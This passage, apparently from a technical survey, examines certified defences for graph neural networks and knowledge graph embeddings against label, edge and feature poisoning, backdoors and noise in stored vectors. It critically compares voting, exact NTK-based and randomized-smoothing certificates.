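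Voting can also protect explanations, the lists of edges that a separate program gives as the reasons for a prediction. Simply dividing the graph works badly here because each edge appears in only one part and can't collect many votes. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) also give each part some slices of the complete graph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge. An attacker can't change these slices, so one altered edge still affects only one vote. On a synthetic benchmark, their method guaranteed that at least two of the five correct edges stayed in the explanation when an attacker changed 6.2 edges on average. They also point out that when node numbers are hashed, renumbering the nodes of the same graph can change both the prediction and its explanation.

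### The network that ignores edges

Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% in node classification when an attacker changes 200 edges. Certifying against that many changes requires splitting the graph into at least 400 parts. An average Cora-ML node has about six edges, so it has a neighbour in at most six of those parts. In the other 394 or more, the model's vote depends only on the node's own features.

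This raises the question of whether the graph is still contributing anything. As with heavy smoothing, the certified model has to beat one that ignores edges. Here that is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that reads only the features of the node it classifies. Gosch and colleagues report these clean accuracies, in per cent, for models trained on 30% of the labels:

| Graph | MLP | GCN | APPNP |
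|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0 | 78.8 | 85.1 |
| CiteSeer | 70.4 | 67.5 | 72.3 |
| Cora | 67.8 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| PubMed | 73.1 | 83.7 | 87.5 |

A GCN starts less than five points above the MLP on Cora-ML and below it on CiteSeer, which leaves little room for a certified model to lose accuracy and still beat the MLP. Li and Wang's 70% can't be compared exactly with the MLP's 74% because the data splits differ, but it is no evidence that the certified model makes good use of the edges.

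### Dividing the training data

Levine and Feizi introduced the voting scheme for poisoning in 2021, in a method for images called Deep Partition Aggregation. Training has to be deterministic, with the starting weights and every other random choice fixed, so that a part the attacker hasn't touched produces exactly the same model as before. The margin theorem then applies.

The scheme works well on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images. According to Gosch and colleagues, 1,000 parts give a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels, and each model still learns from 50 images. Graphs used for node classification have far fewer labels. Cora-ML has 843 in Gosch and colleagues' experiments, so with 80 parts each model gets about ten labels for seven classes. The clean accuracy of a voting GCN then falls to about 40%, compared with 78.77% for a single GCN trained on all the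 labels. With 100 parts, it is just over 20%.

Dividing the edges causes a similar loss. Splitting Cora-ML's edges into 50 parts leaves about 160 in each, so most nodes in a part have no neighbours. A GNN on such a part can do little more than an MLP, and beyond about 30 parts the clean accuracy of the vote drops below the MLP's. Thirty parts can certify at most 15 changed edges. Certifying more with plain division is vacuous, because an MLP is more accurate and ignores edges entirely.

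### Invented labels and edges

Gosch and colleagues address the shortage with Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA), in which each model fills in its own part of the graph. The method assumes an attacker who can flip labels and add or delete edges but can't change features, because the hash uses features to assign each label and edge to a part.

When only the labels are divided, every model still sees the whole graph, and ST-GPA uses it to guess more labels. It starts with label propagation, which passes known labels along the edges:

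$$S^{(i+1)} = \alpha \tilde{A} S^{(i)} + (1-\alpha) Y$$

S holds a score for every node and class, $\tilde{A}$ is the matrix of edges weighted by node degrees, and Y contains the part's real labels. Each round combines the neighbours' scores, weighted by α = 0.9, with the real labels. The 50 nodes with the highest scores for each class then receive that class as a pseudo-label. On Cora-ML, about ten real labels can produce up to 350 pseudo-labels.

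A GNN trained on the enlarged set adds its 50 most confident predictions per class, and a final GNN is trained on all the labels. Label propagation comes first because it needs no training, whereas a GNN trained on ten labels would predict poorly.

When the edges are divided among parts, ST-GPA trains a GNN on the few edges in each part and all the labels. It then adds pseudo-edges between the pairs of nodes that this GNN most confidently puts in the same class. There can be up to 20 times as many pseudo-edges as edges in the original graph. ST-GPA trains a second GNN on the resulting graph, and this GNN casts the part's vote.

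The proof still holds because each part's pseudo-labels and pseudo-edges depend only on that part's own labels or edges and on data that the attacker can't change. One flipped label can distort all the guesses in its part, but it still changes at most one vote.

Across GCN, GAT and APPNP, the additions raised clean accuracy to around 80% with divided labels and 76% with divided edges. Certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the attacker's budget grew than with plain division. The certificates can cover at most 40 flipped labels with 80 parts, and at most 400 changed edges with the 800 parts that Gosch and colleagues use against edge changes. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA certified 66.5% of test nodes against flips of 5% of the labels and 36.2% against flips of 10%, close to the 68.7% and 32.6% of exact label certificates from infinite-width theory. The 66.5% result varied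 widely, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

The label certificates are more convincing than the edge certificates, because their models still use the real graph and no simple network is immune to flipped labels. For the edge certificates with 800 parts, each model starts from about ten real edges, so its first GNN is almost an MLP. The advantage over a plain MLP must then come mostly from the pseudo-edges, which derive from features and labels. A tougher baseline would use no real edges at all. An MLP would generate the pseudo-edges, and a GNN would be trained on those. This baseline would be immune to poisoned edges at any attack budget, so if it matched ST-GPA's accuracy, the edge certificates would be vacuous.

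Gosch and colleagues can certify predictions against flipped labels and changed edges together on PubMed, which they divide into as many as 250 parts. On the smaller graphs, the models become too weak beyond about ten parts, and almost no prediction is certified against even one change.

### The dispute over PGNNCert

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), published a year before ST-GPA, presents certificates against poisoned graphs. Its method, PGNNCert, uses the same edge-centred and node-centred divisions as AGNNCert but trains a separate model on each part. The certificates cover changes to any combination of edges, nodes and features in the training graphs, but not to labels. They apply to both node and graph classification.

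Li and colleagues report that PGNNCert loses little clean accuracy. With a GCN on Cora-ML, it reached 68%, compared with 73% for ordinary training. Its certified accuracy on the same dataset was 58.8% at a perturbation size of 25, using 60 parts. Against injected nodes with five edges each, the node-centred version had higher certified accuracy than the smoothing and sampling methods in their comparison.

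With their default of 50 parts, the certificate can tolerate at most 25 altered votes, which they describe as protection against 25 edges and nodes in total. For node-centred division, this overstates the protection against changed edges, because their theorem allows one poisoned edge to alter two node classifiers. Tolerating 25 altered votes therefore protects against 25 injected nodes but only 12 changed edges.

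Gosch and colleagues call PGNNCert's structure certificates vacuous because an MLP, which ignores edges and so can't be affected by poisoned ones, did better on every graph they tested. They ran PGNNCert's published code on Li and colleagues' data splits with 60 parts, the most they could use before memory became a problem. They report only the node-centred version, which is at a disadvantage here because each changed edge counts twice, but they say the edge-centred version performs similarly. ST-GPA certified only small budgets with 60 parts, and needed 600 to certify larger ones.

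PGNNCert has a wider threat model, but for node classification an MLP also withstands every attack that PGNNCert's proof covers. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't add or delete labelled training nodes. An MLP learns only from labelled nodes, so adding or deleting any other node has no effect on it. Gosch and colleagues argue that PGNNCert's feature certificates don't work for node classification at all, because every node is present in every part. The proof does fail if the attacker changes a labelled node's features, since all the models are trained on them. It holds for changes to unlabelled nodes other than the target, but those nodes' features can't affect an MLP's prediction for the target either.

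Graph classification is outside this dispute. Li and colleagues compare PGNNCert there with bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the training graphs. Certified accuracy against changed edges was:

| Data set and method | No change | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS, edge-centred | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
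| PROTEINS, node-centred | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| DD, bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DD, edge-centred | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD, node-centred | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

PGNNCert clearly beats bagging, but both data sets have only two classes. As on MUTAG, the figures therefore also have to beat the accuracy of always choosing the more common class. The edge-centred figures are only slightly above one half at five edges and well below it at ten.

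### Where ST-GPA stops working

ST-GPA relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Label propagation passes a node's class to its neighbours, and pseudo-edges connect only nodes that seem to belong together. Both are reasonable on citation graphs, where papers mostly cite others in their field. In Cora, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class. On synthetic graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that the method began to help when 60% of edges did so and gave strong results above 70%. A graph in which fraudsters connect mainly to their victims would fall far below that. The certificates would remain valid there, but the models would often vote for the wrong class, and few correct predictions would have a useful margin.

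Computation limits the edge certificates more than the label certificates. With as many pseudo-edges as real ones, processing one part took 1.9 seconds on Cora-ML and 68 seconds on ogbn-arxiv, which has over a million edges. Processing 800 parts would therefore take about 25 minutes on Cora-ML and 15 hours on ogbn-arxiv. The parts can run in parallel, but useful certificates usually need several times more pseudo-edges, and Gosch and colleagues say that this keeps the method from scaling to ogbn-arxiv. Their label certificates work on that graph because label propagation and self-training add only about two more rounds of training per part.

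It is also unclear how much the certificates understate robustness. Gosch and colleagues poisoned the graph with edges designed to harm a single GCN, and the accuracy of their 800 voting models barely changed. In Li and colleagues' test, 40 changes by a standard poisoning attack reduced PGNNCert's accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%. Neither attack was designed for a vote, and other defences had also looked strong until Mujkanovic and colleagues tailored attacks to them. Gosch and colleagues know of no established way to optimise an attack through the training of hundreds of separate models. They point to a 2026 study of label certificates on images, which found the voting bounds overly cautious with few parts and nearly tight with many.

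## Exact proofs about how a model would have been trained

Voting certificates assume that a single changed label always changes the vote of the model trained on it. A less pessimistic proof requires working out what training would have produced from every data set the attacker could supply. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) does this exactly for flipped labels. The same group had already done this approximately for changed node features. Both methods depend on a simplified model of training.

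### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Suppose the attacker may replace the true labels y with any labels ỹ in an allowed set B(y). The operator then trains on ỹ without knowing about the attack. For a target node t, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\tilde y \in B(y)}\ \text{margin}_t(\theta^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta L(\theta,\tilde y)$$

The outer minimisation is the attack, and the inner one is training. In a test-time attack the weights θ are fixed, so only the outer problem remains. When the attack changes the training labels, each candidate attack needs its own training run, and CiteSeer with 120 labelled nodes and six classes has about 57 trillion ways to change exactly six labels. Nested problems like this one are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, and training a neural network is highly nonlinear.

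### Replacing the network with a support vector machine

Training becomes much simpler if the network's layers are infinitely wide. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, then describes it completely. For two nodes i and j, it is

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_i,\ \nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_j\rangle\big]$$

The neural tangent kernel between nodes i and j measures how strongly a training step on node j changes the model's output for node i, averaged over random starting weights. In a GNN, its value depends on the features and edges around both nodes.

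Yilan Chen and colleagues proved in 2021 that an infinitely wide network trained with a particular loss, the soft-margin loss, ends up with the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses this kernel. An SVM predicts by a weighted vote of its m training examples. With labels of +1 and −1, the prediction for node t is the sign of

$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

Training chooses the weights α by solving

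$$\min_\alpha\ -\sum_i \alpha_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} y_i y_j \alpha_i\alpha_j Q_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C$$

where C caps the weight of any one example. This problem is convex, so it has no false minima in which training could get stuck.

In a toy case with two labelled papers, an attacker can change the target's predicted class by flipping one label. Paper A has label +1 and paper B has label −1. The kernel is 1 between each paper and itself, 0.5 between A and B, 0.6 between the target and A, and 0.5 between the target and B. With C = 10, training gives both papers a weight of 2, so the target's score is 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2 and its class is +1. If the attacker flips A's label, training gives both papers a weight of 2/3 and the score becomes −0.73. The flip also changes B's weight, although B's label stays the same.

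### Turning training into constraints

Because SVM training is convex, one can recognise its solution without running it. A set of weights is optimal exactly when there are numbers $u_i, v_i \ge 0$ for which every training example satisfies

$$\tilde y_i\,p_i = 1 + u_i - v_i,\qquad \alpha_i u_i = 0,\qquad (C-\alpha_i)\,v_i = 0$$

Here $p_i$ is the SVM's score for example i after training on ỹ, and $\tilde y_i\,p_i$ is that example's margin. These equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, mean that an example with a margin above 1 gets weight zero, one with a margin below 1 gets weight C, and one with a margin of exactly 1 can get any weight in between. Replacing the inner minimisation in the attacker's problem with these conditions as constraints leaves the optimal solutions unchanged.

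The remaining problem still contains products of unknowns, such as a label times a weight. Since a label is either −1 or +1, linear inequalities can express each product exactly, much as Hojny and colleagues express the product of an uncertain edge and its message. Binary (0/1) variables encode the "either-or" conditions on u and v. This encoding needs upper limits on u and v, and a limit that is too low would exclude real attacks and invalidate the proof. Sabanayagam and colleagues derive the smallest safe limits.

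The result is a mixed-integer linear program with three binary variables per training label, which encode the label itself, whether its weight is zero and whether its weight is C. If the minimum is positive, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the solver has found a set of labels that changes it. A collective certificate adds one binary variable per test node and maximises the number of predictions that a single set of flipped labels can change.

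### What flipped labels can do

The two-class experiments use the two largest classes of several graphs, with ten labelled nodes per class. A budget of 5% is therefore a single flip. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, the collective certificates for 50 random test nodes gave these average certified ratios:

| Flipped labels (of 20) | GCN | SGC | APPNP | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 89.6% | 66.0% |
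| 2 | 55.6% | 63.2% | 62.4% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 49.6% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 46.0% | 42.8% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 37.6% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% | 38.8% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 17.2% |

SGC is a GCN without the ReLUs. Each certificate is exact, but the averages come from only five random seeds, and results vary a lot between them. The GCN's 55.6%, for instance, has a standard deviation of 10.7 points, so many differences between the GNNs are no larger than this variation.

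Per-node certificates are much weaker. With four flips, no prediction on this graph has a per-node certificate, yet more than 40% of the predictions of several GNNs survive any single attack. On the full six-class CiteSeer graph, one flip among 120 labels cuts the GCN's per-node certified accuracy from 66% to 10.7%, and two flips cut it to zero. Because the certificates are exact, the lost predictions really are vulnerable in the infinite-width model.

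### The plateau

The GCN's certified ratio in the table drops quickly up to three flips, barely changes from three to six, and falls sharply by ten. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such a plateau for most architectures, though it was less pronounced on some graphs. It is clearest on Polblogs, a network of political blogs without node features, where the GCN's ratio was 42.4% at two flips, 42.0% from three to six, and 4.4% at ten. Making a synthetic graph denser can produce a plateau, but an MLP sometimes has one too, so edges can't be the whole cause. Sabanayagam and colleagues leave the cause as an open question.

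The way the ratio counts predictions may be part of the reason. In a two-class problem, an attacker who makes the model give every node the same class changes only the predictions for the other class. If the classes are similar in size, nearly half of the predictions stay the same. To change those too, the attacker would have to make the model learn both classes the wrong way round, which should take many more label flips. When the attacker flips all the labels, every prediction reverses and the ratio is zero. If this explanation is right, a ratio of 42% doesn't mean that the model still works, because it may be giving every node the same class.

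### Why edges helped

Ignoring edges, as the MLP does, was a strong defence against poisoned edges but offers no protection against poisoned labels. The MLP had the lowest ratio at small budgets. After one flip, it was 20 points below the GCN on the two-class Cora-ML graph, but the gap was only 0.4 points on the two-class CiteSeer graph.

Experiments that changed the role of the edges support the finding. Up to intermediate budgets, the certified ratio rose when edges had more weight in the model, and when synthetic graphs had more edges or higher homophily, possibly because messages from neighbours make nodes of the same class more alike, so the model depends less on any single label. The effect reverses against strong attackers. After ten flips, the MLP in the table has twice the GCN's ratio, perhaps because the edges then spread wrong labels just as effectively.

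Other design choices gave less consistent results, and the best architecture differed from graph to graph. SGC ranked above the GCN on average on every data set, and on Polblogs its ratio after two flips was 89.6%, compared with 42.4% for the GCN. Extra layers usually lowered robustness.

### Changed features and backdoors

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduces QPCert, the method for changed features. The attacker controls some nodes and can move each one's feature vector by at most a distance δ before training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can also change the target node's features at test time.

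The labels are now fixed and the kernel changes. QPCert first calculates how far the dot product of any two feature vectors can move, then passes these ranges through the kernel's formula to get a lower and an upper limit for every $Q_{ij}$. The program then has to multiply an uncertain weight by an uncertain kernel value. Both vary continuously, so linear constraints can't express the product exactly. QPCert replaces it with a variable $Z_{ij}$ that only has to satisfy

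$$\alpha_j Q^{\text{low}}_{ij} \le Z_{ij} \le \alpha_j Q^{\text{high}}_{ij}$$

This lets the attacker choose each kernel value separately, including combinations that no actual features could produce. The certificate remains valid but is no longer exact. Compared with an attack that followed gradients through training, the bounds were tight for small δ and looser for large δ. QPCert also has no collective version.

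Limiting the size of each change allows guarantees that voting can't give. Gosch and colleagues certified some predictions even when the attacker could alter the features of every labelled node by a limited amount. A voting certificate would guarantee nothing in that case, because it assumes the attacker can completely rewrite each item they control.

An MLP is immune to attacks that poison only unlabelled nodes. Even so, when the attacker controlled 10% of the unlabelled nodes in tests on the two-class Cora-ML graph, nearly all GNNs had higher certified accuracy than the MLP for δ up to 0.1. The edges therefore improved the guarantee even though they exposed the GNNs to the attack. Neither QPCert nor the label method covers added or deleted edges, which is how a KGE is poisoned.

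### From 120 labels to 50,000

The label method's run time depends mainly on the number of labelled nodes. Per-node certificates for two classes took seconds to minutes, but collective ones on Cora-ML took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. With all seven classes of Cora-ML, the exact program was too slow even for single nodes. A relaxed version took about 20 minutes per node, or more than a month for all the unlabelled nodes if run one after another. On CiteSeer, where both versions were feasible, the relaxation lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

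Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, put the limit at a few hundred labelled examples and present a shortcut for larger data sets. They choose C so small that

$$\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac1C$$

Under this condition, increasing any weight never worsens the training objective, whatever the labels are, so every weight rises to C. In the toy case with papers A and B, the condition is C ≤ 2/3. With C = 2/3, both papers have a weight of 2/3 before and after any flip.

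The inner problem is now gone, and the prediction is the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$. Suppose five training examples contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 to the predicted class, for a total of 1.2. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the best attack starts with the largest. One flip lowers the total to 0.2, and a second lowers it to −0.6. The certified radius is therefore exactly one, and finding it takes only sorting and adding. A similar calculation gives exact certificates for more than two classes.

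On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this method certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the data. Levine and Feizi's voting scheme had certified none beyond 500. However, the network certified in this experiment is very simple. It has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, and its inputs are image features from a separate model pretrained without labels.

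A drawback of the small C is that all examples count equally, whereas ordinary SVM training gives more weight to difficult examples and can ignore easy ones. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the best choice for clean accuracy, although they describe the accuracy as competitive. The shortcut uses nothing specific to images, so it should also work with a GNN's kernel. Any loss of accuracy there might be small, since changing C had little effect on accuracy in the QPCert experiments on synthetic graphs.

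Exact proofs can also strengthen a vote by showing how many flips each model can withstand. With kernel regression, which corresponds to a different training loss, ten models on CIFAR-10 then certified a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. But splitting the data for a vote can lose robustness that the base model already has. On the handwritten digits 1 and 7, a single model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best vote's was zero.

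### From infinite width to a real network

The graph results above all come from SVMs with a GNN's kernel. An operator who deploys such an SVM gets the guarantee in full. For an actual network whose narrowest layer has w units, the theory says that its output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt{w}}$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. This expression is about 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million, so making the network a thousand times wider reduces it only sixteenfold. The constant is also unknown. Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that the bound can't be calculated for a particular network until someone works out the constants in the derivation. If they were known, one could certify a finite network whenever the SVM's worst-case margin exceeded the possible difference. At present, a positive margin of 0.001 and one of 0.5 both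 count as certificates for the infinite network, but nobody can say whether either is enough for a real one.

The more detailed bound also grows with the number of layers and as C shrinks. This is a problem for the shortcut that scales to CIFAR-10, because it needs a small C, which also makes the scores small. The equivalence also requires a specific loss and specific starting weights, so it doesn't cover a GNN trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

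Another way to certify a finite network is to bound all the weights that each training step could produce. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that these bounds can become vacuous after a few steps, especially with many classes. For ordinary GNNs, the infinite-width results are therefore most useful as hypotheses about which designs are robust and as a source of attacks. If the exact program finds a harmful set of labels, an operator can retrain the real network on those labels. A changed prediction would show, without any assumption about width, that the trained network is vulnerable.

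## Certificates for noise in the embedding vectors

A trained KGE answers queries from a table of stored vectors, which can change without anyone editing a triple. An operator may round the vectors to save memory or add random noise for privacy, and an intruder could overwrite them. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that makes KGEs less sensitive to these changes, along with a certificate against them. The changes happen after training, so a proof can treat the rest of the model as fixed.

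Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) published a version under the same title at ESWC, a Semantic Web conference, with Robert Hoehndorf as an additional author. In the abstract, they claim consistent gains across several types of KGE but give no figures, so the numbers below are from the 2025 preprint.

### Learning to undo noise

The method treats the negative of a triple's score as its energy E, so plausible triples have low energy. During training, it adds Gaussian noise to the vector of an entity:

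$$\tilde{\mathbf h} = \mathbf h + \alpha\,\varepsilon$$

The spread σ of ε depends on the model, because some KGEs learn vectors with much larger coordinates than others. Song and colleagues set σ to the 99.73% quantile of the coordinates' absolute values. The factor α scales the noise.

If the triple is true, its energy should fall as the noisy vector moves back towards the clean one. The denoising loss therefore compares the step back with the direction in which the energy falls fastest:

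$$L_d = \big\lVert (\mathbf h - \tilde{\mathbf h}) + \nabla_{\tilde{\mathbf h}} E(\tilde{\mathbf h}, \mathbf r, \mathbf t)\big\rVert^2$$

The target here is the added noise with its sign reversed, because otherwise the gradient would not point back to the clean vector. Song and colleagues describe the target as the added noise, without the reversal. Training minimises the model's usual loss plus λ times this loss. The idea comes from score matching, a technique for learning the direction in which data become more probable.

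The effect of the extra loss depends on the scoring function. For TransE with half the squared distance as its energy, the noise cancels out and $L_d$ is $\lVert \mathbf h + \mathbf r - \mathbf t\rVert^2$. The loss then pulls the vectors of true triples together, which ordinary training already does. In DistMult, the gradient with respect to the head vector doesn't depend on that vector, so the model cannot predict the noise. On average, the loss is a constant plus $\sum_i (r_i t_i)^2$, which penalises scores that react strongly to changes in the head. The same applies to TuckER, which combines the three vectors through a shared array of weights, because it is also linear in the head vector. However, a flatter score isn't necessarily more robust, since halving every score flattens it without changing any rankings.

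### From noisy runs to a radius

To certify a prediction, Song and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the query 1,000 times and count how often the correct entity ranks first. From this count they compute a lower bound $\underline p$ on the probability of a correct answer. The certified radius is then

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The formula comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who used it to certify image classifiers.

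Its proof looks for the worst model that fits the votes, as the proof for noise on edges does. Suppose an attacker shifts the vector x by δ. For a noisy vector z, the ratio of its probability density before the shift to its density afterwards is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift. The worst model is correct where the ratio is highest, so it is correct on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ and wrong on the other. To be correct with probability p before the shift, it needs the boundary to be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from x. The shift moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary, and the probability of a correct answer falls to

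$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary, which gives the radius. With 1,000 runs at 99.9% confidence, the formula gives:

| Correct answers | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | below 0.5 | none |
| 700 | 0.65 | 0.4σ |
| 900 | 0.87 | 1.1σ |
| 990 | 0.98 | 2.0σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |

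No prediction can have a certified radius above 2.46σ, however robust it is. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 runs, all with the same answer. Unlike noise on triples, noise on vectors requires no retraining, so this many runs are practical.

### How large a shift the radius covers

The radius is a straight-line distance over all coordinates. In a model with 1,000 coordinates, a radius of 1.1σ lets every coordinate of one vector shift by 0.035σ at the same time. Storing coordinates between −σ and σ in 8 bits changes each by at most 0.004σ and moves the whole vector by at most 0.12σ, well within the radius. With 4 bits, the vector can move by up to 2.0σ, which is outside the radius.

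This calculation covers only the query entity's vector, whereas rounding changes the whole table. Adding noise to all the vectors would extend the certificate to the whole table, but changes to every vector would then count toward the distance. With 1,000 coordinates for each of the 14,541 entities in FB15k-237, 8-bit rounding could move the table by up to 15σ, far beyond the cap of 2.46σ. Privacy noise on every vector causes the same problem. The certificate is better suited to protecting against an intruder who tampers with a single stored vector.

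### Results on FB15k-237

Song and colleagues evaluated the models on certification and on ranking under noise scales of 2 and 5. HousE, which transforms vectors through reflections, was so stable that they raised its scales to 100 and 150 to make the effect of denoising visible. Its MRR figures are therefore not comparable with those of the other models.

| Model | MRR, lower noise | MRR, higher noise | Average radius ÷ σ | Certified accuracy |
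|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.262 | 0.133 | 0.321 | 0.194 |
| RotatE | 0.286 | 0.161 | 0.333 | 0.203 |
| TuckER | 0.255 | 0.141 | 0.520 | 0.253 |
| TuckER with denoising | 0.294 | 0.286 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| HousE | 0.271 | 0.210 | 0.572 | 0.263 |
| HousE with denoising | 0.302 | 0.263 | 0.578 | 0.266 |

Denoising doubled TuckER's MRR at the higher noise level but left its certified accuracy unchanged. HousE's certified accuracy rose by 0.003, or about 60 of the 20,466 test triples. The table doesn't report variation across random seeds, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

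The certified accuracy in the table is for a radius of zero. It counts the triples for which the correct entity provably ranks first in more than half of the noisy runs, so it measures the accuracy of the majority answer, not how large a shift that answer withstands. The average radius is more informative, but it is limited by the cap of 2.46σ. If the average counts triples without a certificate as zero, the certified triples alone average 2.17σ for HousE and 2.06σ for TuckER, not far below the cap. Any improvement from denoising might therefore become visible only with more runs.

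The certificates also can't come from the same test as the ranking results at the higher noise level. In that test, TuckER ranked the correct entity first for only 9.2% of queries. Each certified triple has to be correct in more than half of its runs, so certifying 25.3% of the triples would alone require at least 12.6%. Either the noise was weaker for the certificates or the queries were easier. The radii are also given only as multiples of σ, which differs between models, so a larger figure in the table may not mean a larger absolute distance.

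This test has no denoised versions of TransE and RotatE, but a second test includes them, on questions that take one to three steps through the graph. On one-step questions, denoising raised TransE's MRR from 34.2% to 34.6% and lowered RotatE's from 43.8% to 43.7%. Among the properly reported two-step results, Rot-Pro, a variant of RotatE, gained the most, from 7.8% to 9.0%. The 44.2% printed for ComplEx must be an error, because the same row gives a Hits@10 of 8.0%. Song and colleagues report an improvement of about 0.4% on unperturbed link prediction.

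The paper illustrates the gains with the question of which time zone Missouri's capital is in. The denoised Rot-Pro ranks Eastern Time first, which the paper counts as correct, while the ordinary Rot-Pro ranks Central Time first. Jefferson City is on Central Time, so the ordinary model was right. Certified accuracy also depends on which answers are counted as correct, so errors like this can affect it.

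### The majority answer and the model itself

Cohen and colleagues prove their guarantee only for the smoothed model, but Song and colleagues state it for the base KGE itself. They argue that the difference between the two models becomes negligible at high confidence. However, the confidence level only concerns how well the runs estimate p, not how the base model behaves at a particular shifted vector.

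A simple counterexample is a model that is wrong only when its vector has moved between 0.1σ and 0.2σ in one direction. Gaussian noise moves the vector into that range 3.9% of the time, so the model is correct in 96.1% of runs. If this probability is known exactly, the formula gives a radius of 1.76σ. A shift of 0.15σ, which is within that radius, still makes the unmodified model wrong, although the majority answer under noise stays correct.

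*TrajRS* (2026) avoids this mistake when certifying a similar yes-or-no event for forecasts of pedestrians' movements. It defines a separate smoothed model that outputs 1 if the event's probability is at least one half, and states the guarantee for that model.

For some KGEs the radius does hold for the unmodified model, but for a geometric reason. In DistMult and TuckER, the difference between two candidates' scores is linear in the query entity's vector. The candidates therefore tie along a flat boundary, and the same is true of TransE with straight-line distance. The correct entity ranks first only if the vector lies on the right side of every boundary. Let a be the distance to the nearest one. Noise stays on the right side of that boundary with probability Φ(a/σ), and it can't stay on the right side of all of them more often than that. Hence

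$$p \le \Phi(a/\sigma) \quad\text{and so}\quad \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \le a$$

The certified radius never exceeds the true one, provided that all other vectors stay fixed.

For these models, however, nobody needs the noise, because a is easy to calculate. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about linear classifiers with two classes. For TransE, with t as the top-ranked entity and t′ as any other candidate,

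$$a = \min_{t'} \frac{\lVert \mathbf h+\mathbf r-\mathbf t'\rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbf h+\mathbf r-\mathbf t\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert \mathbf t-\mathbf t'\rVert}$$

In the toy film graph, the query (Tim Burton, directed, ?) leads to the point (1, 0), which is 0.2 from Alice in Wonderland and 0.3 from Big Fish. The two films are 0.5 apart, so the boundary between them is (0.09 − 0.04)/(2 × 0.5) = 0.05 from the query point. All the other boundaries are farther away. Alice in Wonderland therefore stays first under any shift of Burton's vector smaller than 0.05, while some shifts slightly larger than 0.05 put Big Fish first. Smoothing with σ = 0.2 would certify only shifts up to about 0.03. The exact calculation takes one comparison per candidate, and its guarantee is certain.

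This shortcut doesn't work for ConvE, which passes the vectors through a neural network, or for models such as RotatE whose distances produce curved boundaries. Anyone running these models would have to deploy the vote to get the guarantee. They also wouldn't know the correct entity in advance, so they would need extra runs to pick the leading answer. With few runs, the vote may be too close to establish a winner, and the smoothed model then abstains. In Cohen and colleagues' image experiments, it abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 runs and on 4% with 1,000. An attacker can make abstentions more common by shifting an input to just inside its certified radius, where the true majority is very small.

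### Moved vectors and edited triples

*New publication at ESWC 2026* (Bio-Ontology Research Group, 2026) lists continual updates, rounding, privacy noise and manipulation among the causes of shifted vectors. The ESWC abstract also mentions noisy triples. But a certificate with a radius of 1.1σ helps against an edited triple only if retraining provably moves the vectors by less than this radius. The method comes with no such proof, and a single edit can move many vectors at once.

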